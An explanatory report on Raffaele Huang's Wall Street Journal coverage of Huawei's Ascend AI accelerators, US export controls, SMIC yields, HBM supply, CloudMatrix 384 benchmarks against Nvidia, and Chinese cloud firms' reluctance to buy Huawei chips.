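# Raffaele Huang's reporting on Huawei's Ascend chips and China's push for domestic AI hardware

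## The reporter, the chips and the US restrictions

Raffaele Huang is a Wall Street Journal reporter in Singapore who covers Asia's technology companies. Huang often writes about Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, and especially about its Ascend processors. Chinese firms hope to use these for artificial intelligence in place of chips from the American company Nvidia. The US government has restricted Huawei's access to American technology since 2019 and has kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, so news about an Ascend chip is usually also news about how well those restrictions work.

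Before moving to Singapore, Huang worked in Beijing, mainly on corporate news about cars and technology, according to the National Press Foundation's profile, *Raffaele Huang*. Huang's co-authors on chip stories include Stu Woo, Tracy Qu, Sherry Qin and Liza Lin, who also writes from Singapore about China's internet and semiconductor industries. Huang, Lin and Woo won the 2024 Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade for a series on China's drive to phase out US technology. The National Press Foundation, which gives the award, praised them for obtaining Document 79, a 2022 Chinese government directive that orders state-owned companies to replace foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. Senate and House committees have cited the series.

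Huang and Qu were finalists for international reporting in the 2025 Livingston Awards, which go to journalists under 35. Wallace House's *Announcing the 2025 Livingston Awards Finalists* (2025) lists them for work released in 2024. Their three-story series, which Wallace House lists as *China’s Chip Evasions*, covered ways around US limits on advanced chips. In 2024 the Journal reported that a 26-year-old student had packed six Nvidia processors in a suitcase in Singapore and taken them to China, according to TweakTown's *There's an underground network smuggling NVIDIA AI GPUs into China*. The following year, Huang's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* described firms that flew suitcases of hard drives abroad instead.

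### Where the information comes from

Most of the Journal's stories about Chinese chips rely on "people familiar with the matter". The reporters know who these sources are and think they are well placed, but have agreed not to name them. A source might work for the chip's maker, a customer or a supplier, and the reader cannot tell which. Such sources can reveal what companies do not publish, such as which customers are testing a chip, how many they have ordered and when deliveries should start.

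They are much weaker evidence of how good a chip is. OODA Loop's *Huawei Readies New Chip to Challenge Nvidia, Surmounting U.S. Sanctions* summarizes the Journal's August 2024 story on the Ascend 910C, in which unnamed people said Huawei had told potential clients the chip was comparable to Nvidia's H100. Even if they reported Huawei's claim accurately, the claim may have been wrong, because Huawei was trying to sell the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei already has a new chip to rival Nvidia's AI GPUs* pointed out that nobody had specified the benchmark behind the comparison.

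Reuters' *Huawei readies new AI chip to challenge Nvidia in China, WSJ reports* (2024) repeated the comparison the same day, credited it to the Journal, and had no reply from Huawei. The comparison's appearance in several outlets doesn't make it better supported, because they all relied on the same informants.

Some of the stories relied on other kinds of evidence. In September 2025 Huang and Qin covered chip plans that Huawei had announced publicly, so anyone could check the wording, though the performance figures were Huawei's own forecasts. Emont, Woo and colleagues (2026) drew partly on shipping records for their November 2026 story on Nvidia's Asian business, *L'azzardo cinese di Jensen Huang* (the Italian translation). They told readers that the records didn't show how many of the chips had arrived or where they had come from.

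Huang wrote only some of the Journal's stories on these subjects. CSET's *Huawei Readies New Chip to Challenge Nvidia, Surmounting U.S. Sanctions* (2024), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre, gives the title and date of the 910C story but not its reporters, and Reuters did not name them either. Reuters' *Alibaba Develops New AI Inference Chip* (2025) summarises a Journal story on a new chip from the technology company Alibaba, likewise without naming its reporters. Lingling Wei, the Journal's chief China correspondent, wrote a much-cited account of how Beijing rations scarce chipmaking capacity with Ramkumar and Whelan, not Huang (*America’s semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*, 2025).

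| Date | Subject of the Journal's story | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2024 | Huawei's Ascend 910C | Unconfirmed |
| April 2025 | Huawei's Ascend 910D | Raffaele Huang and Liza Lin |
| 29 August 2025 | Alibaba's new chip | Unconfirmed |
| 18 September 2025 | Huawei's announced chip plans | Raffaele Huang and Sherry Qin |
| November 2025 | Rationing of Chinese chipmaking capacity | Lingling Wei, Amrith Ramkumar and Robbie Whelan |
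| November 2026 | Nvidia's business in Asia | Emont, Woo, Kowsmann and Raffaele Huang |

### What an AI accelerator does, and how companies make one

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. This arithmetic is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and the individual multiplications rarely depend on each other's results. A chip with thousands of simple units working in parallel therefore does this far faster than an ordinary processor with a few complex ones. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and all the chips in the Ascend family are AI accelerators.

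Companies use accelerators for two jobs, training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly making predictions from data, measuring the error, and adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce it, across an enormous body of text or images. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which must keep exchanging results, so a slow connection or a single failed chip can hold up all the others. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. The parameters no longer change, and a small group of chips can serve one user without waiting for the rest of the data centre. Outlook Business' *China Doubles Down on Homegrown AI Chips* describes training as far more demanding, and the top-tier chips and connections for it as hard to obtain at scale in China. News that a Chinese company "uses" a domestic accelerator is therefore of little value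 unless it specifies whether the chip is used for training or inference.

Huawei designs its chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The world's largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and China's largest is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). A foundry prints many copies of a circuit onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer, and cuts the disc into rectangles called dies. A manufacturer can package several dies together as one processor. Foundries label their generations of technology in nanometres. The labels no longer measure any particular part of the circuit, but a lower number still means that more transistors fit into the same area.

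Yield, the share of dies that work, falls sharply as dies get larger. In the simplest textbook model, fatal defects occur at random with an average density D per square centimetre, and a die of area A has none with probability e^(−AD). If D is 0.2, a die of one square centimetre, about the size of a phone chip, works 82% of the time, while a die of six square centimetres, nearer the size of an AI accelerator, works only 30% of the time. From 600 square centimetres of silicon, the foundry gets about 490 good phone chips or 30 good accelerators. These numbers are illustrative, and designers can rescue some damaged dies by switching off the faulty part. A foundry that makes phone chips well can therefore still find accelerators slow and expensive to make.

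The last ingredient is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the accelerator so that data reaches it quickly. During inference, the chip has to read all of a conventional language model's parameters to produce each new word or fragment of a word for a single user. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can produce at most 20 fragments a second for that user, however fast its arithmetic. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate HBM production, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*. A shortage of either good dies or HBM can therefore leave China short of accelerators.

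### The restrictions, 2019 to May 2025

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List on 16 May 2019, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. The department's stated reason was that Huawei had sold technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions and then obstructed the investigation, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The first version of the ban had large loopholes. American companies could still sell chips to Huawei if they made them outside the United States, and Huawei could design its own replacements and have foreign foundries produce them.

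The Commerce Department closed the loopholes in its restrictions in two steps. In May 2020 it barred foundries anywhere in the world from using US technology to make chips HiSilicon had designed, and in August it extended the rule to every chip made with US technology and meant for Huawei. That ended Huawei's supply from TSMC, which had manufactured the original Ascend 910. Huawei relied partly on stockpiled chips, but its revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. Early in 2023 it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with the 240 million it sold in 2019.

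SMIC was the obvious domestic substitute, and Commerce listed it too, in December 2020, but the restriction was poorly worded. Officials were to presume against licences only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and hardly any equipment fits that description. Industry sources told CSIS that more than 90% of the tools for one generation of chips can sometimes be used for the next. The listing reliably blocked only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits, and Washington also needed the Dutch government's help to do that, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of complete EUV machines. SMIC could still buy the older deep ultraviolet machines, which TSMC had used to mass-produce 7-nanometre chips by 2018.

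On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its chip restrictions from individual companies to all of China. The new rules barred sales to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds, including the H100. They also restricted chipmaking tools and the spare parts, software updates and expert advice that keep them running. CSIS believed Washington wanted to push Chinese chip manufacturing back to the level before 14 nanometres, not just freeze it where it was.

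Less than a year later, on 29 August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The phone's main processor was a 7-nanometre chip that HiSilicon had designed and SMIC had made. It was the first public sign that Huawei had a domestic source of advanced chips, three years after losing access to TSMC. Chinese state media celebrated the phone as proof that the sanctions had failed.

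CSIS thought the breakthrough was real but the conclusion was too hasty. SMIC had been working on this version of its process since at least early 2020, and by July 2022 it was already selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining, so much of the work came before the October rules. The work also depended on foreign equipment. Industry experts told the think tank that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre plant needs. The phone was weaker evidence of progress in AI than the celebrations implied, because a phone processor is a small die and nobody could work out SMIC's yield on a large one from the launch alone.

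Whether the sanctions drove this progress is disputed. In 2026 Huawei's chairman credited the US government with enabling China's chip supply chain "to truly grow" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long made a similar argument. Both men had a commercial interest in making it, but it has some independent support. CSIS found that Beijing had been funding chip self-sufficiency since at least 2014, but raised it from an industrial goal to a top national security priority only after the US moved against Huawei and ZTE, another telecoms company.

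Washington tightened the rules again in October 2023 and December 2024 to fix loopholes and restrict more chipmaking tools, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). One problem was that chip companies kept designing weaker products to fit under each new limit, such as Nvidia's H20 for the Chinese market. Another was smuggling, which the outgoing Biden administration responded to in early 2025 with the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have made many more countries apply for licences to import American AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the whole system depends on powers the rules don't grant, namely to check who is using a chip after its sale, to detect its diversion through a third country, and to stop a barred customer from renting equivalent computing power over the internet. The people in Huang's suitcase stories exploited these gaps.

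In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence for them. Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge, which covered H20 chips in stock and existing purchase commitments, according to Xataka On's *Huawei’s New AI GPU Could Deliver Knockout Blow to Nvidia in China*. The charge was not an estimate of the sales Nvidia would lose in China. The order removed the main Nvidia option legally available to Chinese buyers such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and left Huawei as the obvious alternative. Huang and Lin published their story on the Ascend 910D that same month.

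Earlier rules had governed what Americans and their suppliers could sell to China. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance on the use of China's own chips. Caixin Global's *U.S. Blocks Use of Huawei’s Most Advanced Chips* (2025) reported that the guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and called their development and production "likely" violations of US export controls. The reasoning followed from the rules of 2020. If Huawei and its foundry needed US technology to make the chips and had no licence for it, then anyone who used the chips, in the United States or elsewhere, was dealing in illegal goods and risked penalties.

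The department soon softened the text. It dropped a phrase about the use of Huawei's chips "anywhere in the world" and said it had only meant to alert the industry to a risk, according to Lim in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*. China's government still accused Washington of undermining the tariff truce the two countries had just reached in Geneva, and its commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for any organisation or person who helped carry out the US measures. A company outside both countries that was considering Ascend chips now risked US penalties if it bought them and Chinese penalties if it refused because of the US measures. It is unclear how many such companies existed. Malaysia's deputy communications minister said that month that the country's national AI programme would run on Ascend chips, but her office then withdrew the remark. Huawei told Fortune that it had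 not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

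## Huawei's claims to match Nvidia, August 2024 to spring 2025

The Journal reported on both the 910C and the 910D before the Commerce Department named them in its May 2025 guidance. When its August 2024 story relayed Huawei's claim that the 910C was comparable to Nvidia's H100, Chinese internet and telecom companies had been testing the chip for some weeks. According to Reuters, the interested buyers included TikTok's owner ByteDance, the search company Baidu and the state-owned phone operator China Mobile. Early talks suggested orders of more than 70,000 chips worth around $2 billion, or roughly $28,600 each, and Huawei wanted to start shipping as soon as October.

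These numbers were tentative. TrendForce's *Huawei Rumored to Launch New High-End AI Chip, Potentially Rivaling NVIDIA's H100* (2024), a summary from a Taiwanese market research company, describes the talks as preliminary. Unlike Reuters, it also says that the delivery date could still change and that Huawei was already behind on the chips it was making at the time. Tom's Hardware reported a more optimistic view from Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who thought the 910C could outperform the B20, a chip Nvidia was then designing for China, but gave no details.

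The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, against 80 in the standard H100. The research group Epoch AI puts its memory speed at about 3.2 terabytes a second, close to the H100's 3.35. Its peak arithmetic speed is about three-quarters of the H100's, by Huawei's own later numbers. These specifications could fairly be called "comparable", but a buyer can't tell from them how fast the chip runs a real model, or whether thousands of the chips can train one for weeks without breaking down.

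The legal alternative for Chinese buyers was the H20, which had far less processing power than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) calculates that the H200, a close relative of the H100 with faster memory, has more than six times the H20's processing power. A chip with three-quarters of the H100's processing power would therefore have over four times the H20's. ByteDance and Baidu had good reason to test the 910C even if they doubted Huawei's comparison.

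### The 910D and the engineers' verdict

In April 2025 Huang and Lin reported that Huawei was preparing to test a more powerful chip, the 910D. According to Lim's *China's Huawei encroaches further on Nvidia's turf*, Huawei expected the first samples as early as late May and hoped the chip would beat the H100. The Decoder's *China's AI strategy*, citing the same Journal story, adds that Huawei was using new packaging methods to join several dies into one processor. The 910D would draw much more power than an H100 and use it less efficiently.

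One would expect this from a company whose foundry can't make its transistors much smaller. Joining more dies gives the processor more transistors, but each calculation still uses about as much energy as before, and moving data between the dies takes extra energy.

Huang and Lin also returned to the claim of the previous August. Engineers who had used both chips told them that the 910C fell short of the H100. This is better evidence than the original comparison because the engineers, though also anonymous, were describing chips they had worked with, while the earlier sources were passing on what Huawei told its customers. The engineers gave no figure for the shortfall, and it is unclear what kind of work they had in mind. Huawei's hope that the 910D would beat the H100, a 2022 chip, also suggests that the 910C fell short, since this would be a modest aim for the successor to a chip that had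 already matched it.

Huawei's sales were growing. Huang and Lin reported that the company expected to ship more than 800,000 910B and 910C chips in 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 Ascend units for the year.

Huawei's plans never mentioned the 910D by name. TrendForce's *Huawei's Quad-Chiplet 910D Reportedly Takes Shape with Advanced Packaging to Challenge NVIDIA* (June 2025) described a Huawei patent filing for a four-die processor, which was probably connected to the 910D. Three months later, Huawei published a roadmap that went directly from the 910C to the 950, 960 and 970 series, and said it was also developing other chips.

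The chip the industry had called the 910D is probably Huawei's 950DT, although Huawei hasn't confirmed it. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) cites people familiar with Huawei's plans, who said that the 910D would arrive in late 2026 with four dies and that Huawei was aiming for 100,000 units. Huawei had announced the same date for the 950DT. If the two are the same chip, it missed its performance target by a wide margin, because Epoch AI puts the 950DT at roughly half the H100's arithmetic speed.

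### Sixty per cent of an H100

Early in 2025, researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, estimated that the 910C delivered about 60% of the H100's performance in inference. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reported that this was better than expected, and that programmers could improve performance by hand-tuning the chip's low-level routines.

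DeepSeek was in a good position to judge, since it ran large models every day and had no Ascend chips to sell. But it had just announced collaborations with Huawei, so it was not entirely disinterested. The estimate also reached the press indirectly. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traced it to AGIHunt, an account on the messaging app WeChat, and gave it as "up to" 60%. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, by a chip analyst, notes that DeepSeek's reports have since disappeared from the web. That makes it hard to check which model the researchers ran, at what numerical precision, and for how many users at once, any of which could change the ratio.

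Later writers have used the estimate inaccurately. McGuire cites it to support a statement about training, which it didn't cover, and then describes the H100 as 60% better than the 910C. If the 910C does 60% of the H100's work, the H100 is about 67% better.

No comparable figure exists for training. Yuchen Jin, an AI engineer quoted by Tom's Hardware, considered reliability over long training runs a critical weakness of Chinese processors. A Huawei-led team has since used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*. Post-training refines an existing model and takes less time than training one from scratch, so this only partly answers Jin's objection.

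### How the CloudMatrix 384 works

Huawei also responded to having a weaker chip by connecting more of them. By April 2025 it had installed the CloudMatrix 384 system in its data centres in Wuhu, in eastern China, according to TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*. The system links 384 of the 910C chips so closely that software can treat them as one machine, an arrangement known as a supernode. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work for Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI infrastructure company, describe the design in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*.

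The design suits models like DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 671 gigabytes, so it takes six 910Cs just to hold them. R1 is also a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token (a word or a fragment of one). The model therefore uses only about 37 billion parameters for any one token, which saves much arithmetic but creates a lot of network traffic. In each of these layers, the system must send the token's data to whichever chips hold its eight experts and then collect the results, so a slow network leaves chips idle.

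Huawei builds the system from 48 nodes, each with eight 910Cs, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips that direct the traffic. The nodes fill twelve racks, four to a rack. Another four racks contain only switches, with 112 switch chips in seven groups of sixteen. Each of a node's seven switches links to every switch in one of the groups. Data going from one node to another passes through a switch in the first node, one in the switch racks and one in the second node.

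The switch racks can carry all the data the nodes can send at once. Zuo and colleagues report that a connection between nodes has less than 3% less bandwidth than one inside a node, and adds less than a millionth of a second of delay. In most AI clusters the difference is much larger, so engineers have to keep the chips that exchange the most data inside the same node.

This speed is expensive because copper cables can't carry such fast signals across 16 racks. Huawei instead uses optical fibre, with a device at each end to convert between electricity and light. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), counts 6,912 of these devices in one system. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar design for 256 H100s but never put it into production, because all the optical parts made it too costly, power-hungry and unreliable.

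### What Huawei measured

Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 32 of the 48 nodes, or 256 chips. They ran the two stages of inference on separate nodes, with twelve for prefill and twenty for decode. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, they generate the answer one step at a time, and memory speed usually matters more. The 160 decode chips contain 320 dies, enough for each die to hold just one expert per layer.

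The team compared its results with figures others had published for Nvidia chips. One set came from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, running on H100s. The others came from DeepSeek, which used the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, which has slower links between chips.

| Tokens per second, per chip | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| 910C in the CloudMatrix | 5,655 | 1,943 |
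| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test run | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's everyday service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

In Huawei's own measurements, the 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in prefill and 89% in decode. The engineers in Huang and Lin's story were therefore right, though the gap was much smaller than DeepSeek's 60% figure implies.

Huawei's claim to have beaten Nvidia in these tests rests on a different measure, each chip's speed divided by its theoretical peak. Zuo and colleagues calculated 3.76 tokens a second per trillion operations in prefill for the 910C, against 3.18 for the H100. Their ratios imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the 910C and almost 2,000 trillion for the H100. The 910C used its smaller capacity more fully, which is a credit to Huawei's software and network, but a customer would still need more 910Cs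 than H100s to process tokens at the same rate.

The paper's headline prefill figure, 6,688 tokens a second, is also higher than any the team measured. It is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts. The decode result also assumes that 70% of the model's guesses about the next token are right, which lets it write more than one token per step. The SGLang result uses the same assumption, so the assumption doesn't favour Huawei.

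Several factors may explain the gap between 60% and 90%. Huawei's engineers had rewritten much of the software for this one model, the kind of tuning DeepSeek's researchers had expected to help. They also had a faster network. With the experts spread over 256 processors, collecting the results took 149 microseconds on the CloudMatrix and 360 on DeepSeek's H800s. The 90% figure is for a whole system on a job that suits it, and a customer who buys a few 910Cs to run another model could easily do worse.

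Generating tokens faster for each user lowers a chip's total output. The decode figure allows up to 50 milliseconds per token, or about 20 tokens a second for each user. When the team tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, each chip could serve only 8 requests at once instead of 96, and its output fell to 538 tokens a second. Huawei also converted R1 from its usual 8-bit number format to another, and the converted model scored close to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

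### Against Nvidia's 72-chip rack

By the time the CloudMatrix appeared, Nvidia had moved on from the H100 to its Blackwell generation. Its GB200 NVL72 puts 72 Blackwell chips into one rack. Huawei's system has 384 chips, 5.3 times as many. Patel and colleagues estimate that each Huawei chip has a third of a Blackwell's performance, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also puts the gap at three times. On those estimates, Huawei's system has about 1.8 times the total performance of the NVL72.

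The published totals are 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) for Huawei and 180 for Nvidia, a ratio of 1.7. The small difference arises because a 910C's 0.78 petaflops is slightly less than a third of a Blackwell's 2.5. The table shows SemiAnalysis's comparison, both in total and per chip.

| CloudMatrix 384 relative to Nvidia's rack | Whole system | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
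| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 1.7 times | 0.31 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times | 0.68 |
| Memory speed | 2.1 times | 0.39 |
| Power | 4.1 times | 0.77 |

Huawei's system therefore draws about two and a half times as much power per operation. Patel and colleagues think China can supply the extra power, because since about 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid. They see silicon as the country's real constraint. But Huawei's approach also uses a lot of silicon, since it takes more than three 910Cs to replace one Blackwell.

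Totals like these are peaks, which a machine would reach only if every arithmetic unit were always busy, and the chips running R1 fell well below them. Each token needs roughly 74 billion operations, two for every active parameter, not counting the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. A 910C processing 5,655 tokens a second therefore performs about 420 trillion useful operations each second, or 28% of its 8-bit peak. In decode the figure is about 10%. The same calculation gives 24% and 8% for the H100, so the shortfall is common to both companies' chips.

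Much of the loss comes from waiting for memory, for other chips, or for an overloaded expert. Uneven work among the experts alone reduced prefill speed by about 15%, judging by the gap between the measured and projected results. The arithmetic units are not the main cause, since large multiplications on their own ran at 77% to 83% of the 910C's peak in Zuo and colleagues' tests. Some chips also have no work at all. When the team simulated a supernode of this size with realistic jobs, it could assign about 94% of the chips, because the jobs didn't fit together exactly.

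Two further points favour Nvidia. The comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic, but Blackwell chips, unlike the 910C, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is much faster when a model tolerates the lower precision. Epoch AI also considers CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. This hardly affects a test that Huawei's own engineers tuned, but it matters more to customers who must move years of Nvidia code themselves.

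The CloudMatrix also needs a large supply of chips. The 70,000 chips customers were discussing in August 2024 would fill only 182 systems. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that even under very generous assumptions about production, Huawei would build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

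## Scarce chips and Beijing's choices, summer to December 2025

Huawei made up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, so it needed a larger supply. In 2025 SMIC was slow to make large advanced dies and had to discard many of them, and Huawei relied heavily on foreign high-bandwidth memory.

### Why SMIC couldn't simply make more

To print one layer of a circuit, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon disc called a wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how close together the lines can be. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC's deep ultraviolet machines use 193 nanometres, which is too long to print the finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip in a single exposure. SMIC therefore splits such a layer into as many as four sparser patterns and prints them in turn, fitting each set of lines into the gaps between the others.

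Every extra pattern takes machine time, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. It also adds a chance of a defect, and a pattern a few nanometres out of place can ruin a die. In *China’s chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024), an analyst at the research firm Yole Group said the extra complexity and cost made the method less economical for mass production. One of the article's unnamed sources also blamed Chinese equipment. On at least one trial line, engineers had to replace it with foreign machines to get reasonable output.

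The example below shows how much defects matter for a large processor. The die sizes are Epoch AI's figures for the 910C and its successor, the 950, and the other numbers are invented. Each processor needs two working dies. The example assumes a 300-millimetre wafer and random defects, and ignores packaging losses.

| Invented example, per wafer | Dies of 665 mm² (910C) | Dies of 400 mm² (950) |
|---|---|---|
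| Dies that fit | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies, 0.2 defects per cm² | 21 | 64 |
| Processors, 0.2 defects per cm² | 10 | 32 |
| Working dies, 0.1 defects per cm² | 41 | 96 |
| Processors, 0.1 defects per cm² | 20 | 48 |

The smaller dies use 40% less silicon per processor, but at the higher defect density a wafer produces three times as many processors as it would with the larger dies. Halving the defects doubles the output of the larger design and raises the output of the smaller one by half. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for the 950 because of yield, as the 950 depends more on SMIC than the 910C did.

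Estimates of the 910C's yield vary. In late 2024 TrendForce relayed a report that put it at about 20%, compared with about 50% for the older 910B. Commercial production generally needs around 70%. In February 2025 the Financial Times put the 910C's yield near 40%, which made the Ascend production line profitable for the first time, according to Tsai and Li (2025) of the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. Huawei was aiming for 60%. Three months later an analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated the yield at only 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

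It is unclear whether these percentages refer to dies or to finished processors. The 910C combines two 910B dies. If half the dies work and nobody tests them before pairing, only a quarter of the processors will work, which is close to the lowest estimate. Manufacturers normally test dies first to avoid this waste.

### Dies from Taiwan, memory from South Korea

Some of the dies in Huawei's processors came from TSMC rather than SMIC. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify their makers, found a TSMC-made 910B in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). A year later it opened several 910Cs and again found TSMC dies, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, as Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported. TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights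 had examined in 2024 and that the company had since stopped making it, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls. They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Even if all the 2024 chips had been 910Cs, and most weren't, the two years' chips would have contained about 2.5 million dies, so TSMC's dies alone could have covered them, leaving aside packaging losses. SMIC supplied some of the dies, but the shipment totals don't show how many. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026.

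Patel and colleagues considered memory the tighter limit. By their count, China had acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung shipped 7 million of these to China between 2 December 2024, when Washington announced restrictions on HBM, and 31 December, when it began requiring full compliance. They also describe a later smuggling route, in which suppliers sent non-functional chips to China for the HBM attached to them.

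Once the foreign stacks ran out, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have built more than 5 million with unlimited HBM. They dismissed slower types of memory as unsuitable for leading models, though Epoch AI thinks Huawei later used one in a 2026 chip.

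### How many Ascends Huawei shipped

Huang and Lin's April forecast of more than 800,000 chips for 2025 has held up well. The market research company IDC later counted about 812,000, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The US government's estimate was the furthest from IDC's count. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei's production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025).

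| Date | Source | Ascends in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Financial Times, via Tsai and Li | 400,000 planned |
| April 2025 | Huang and Lin | More than 800,000 expected |
| May 2025 | Mizuho, via TechNode | 700,000 |
| June 2025 | Kessler | 200,000 at most |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |
| 2026 | IDC, via Khaleej Times | 812,000 |

Kessler may have been counting only what Huawei could make without TSMC's dies, which would explain much of the difference. Patel and colleagues thought his figure was wrong. Kessler warned Congress not to take comfort from it, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

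Counts for the whole Chinese industry are less consistent. IDC puts Chinese companies' shipments at 1.65 million accelerator cards in 2025. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.123 million for 2026, a rise of 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. DIGITIMES counts only high-end chips for cloud data centres, which may explain part of the gap.

### Alibaba's chip and the reluctant customers

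On 29 August 2025 the Journal reported that Alibaba, China's largest cloud-computing company, was testing an AI chip of its own. People familiar with the chip said it could handle a wider range of inference tasks than Alibaba's earlier designs and that a Chinese company was manufacturing it, according to Slashdot's *Alibaba Creates AI Chip To Help China Fill Nvidia Void*. TSMC had made an earlier Alibaba AI processor, but Washington has since barred it from making leading-edge AI chips for China. The new chip, which was not meant for training, was compatible with software written for Nvidia's chips, so Alibaba's engineers could keep much of their existing code.

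Alibaba could have bought from Huawei instead. People close to China's private cloud companies told the Journal that these firms had avoided bulk orders of Huawei's chips because Huawei competes with them in cloud services, even though officials had suggested that they support the national champion. A company that relied on Ascends would depend on a rival for its most important equipment, and Huawei runs its own cloud on the same chips.

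The Information's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Rival Huawei Struggles to Win at Home* had reported similar reluctance in June. Employees at ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and smaller firms said that the three giants were testing Huawei's chips but had not yet ordered many, and still preferred Nvidia's. Rivalry was only part of the explanation. According to *Huawei struggles to break Nvidia's AI chip grip in China*, a summary of the same report, tests at ByteDance and Alibaba had found that the 910C overheated and that its software was limited, and some firms worried about breaking American trade law. Rivalry had also not stopped ByteDance from ordering more than 100,000 of Huawei's 910Bs in 2024, according to a TrendForce report from that year, though Huawei's production problems delayed the deliveries.

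Engineers complained to the Journal mostly about training. They said Chinese chips, including Huawei's, overheated and broke down during training runs. When that happens, engineers usually have to restart from the last saved copy of the model, losing the work done since then on every chip in the run. Huawei declined to comment.

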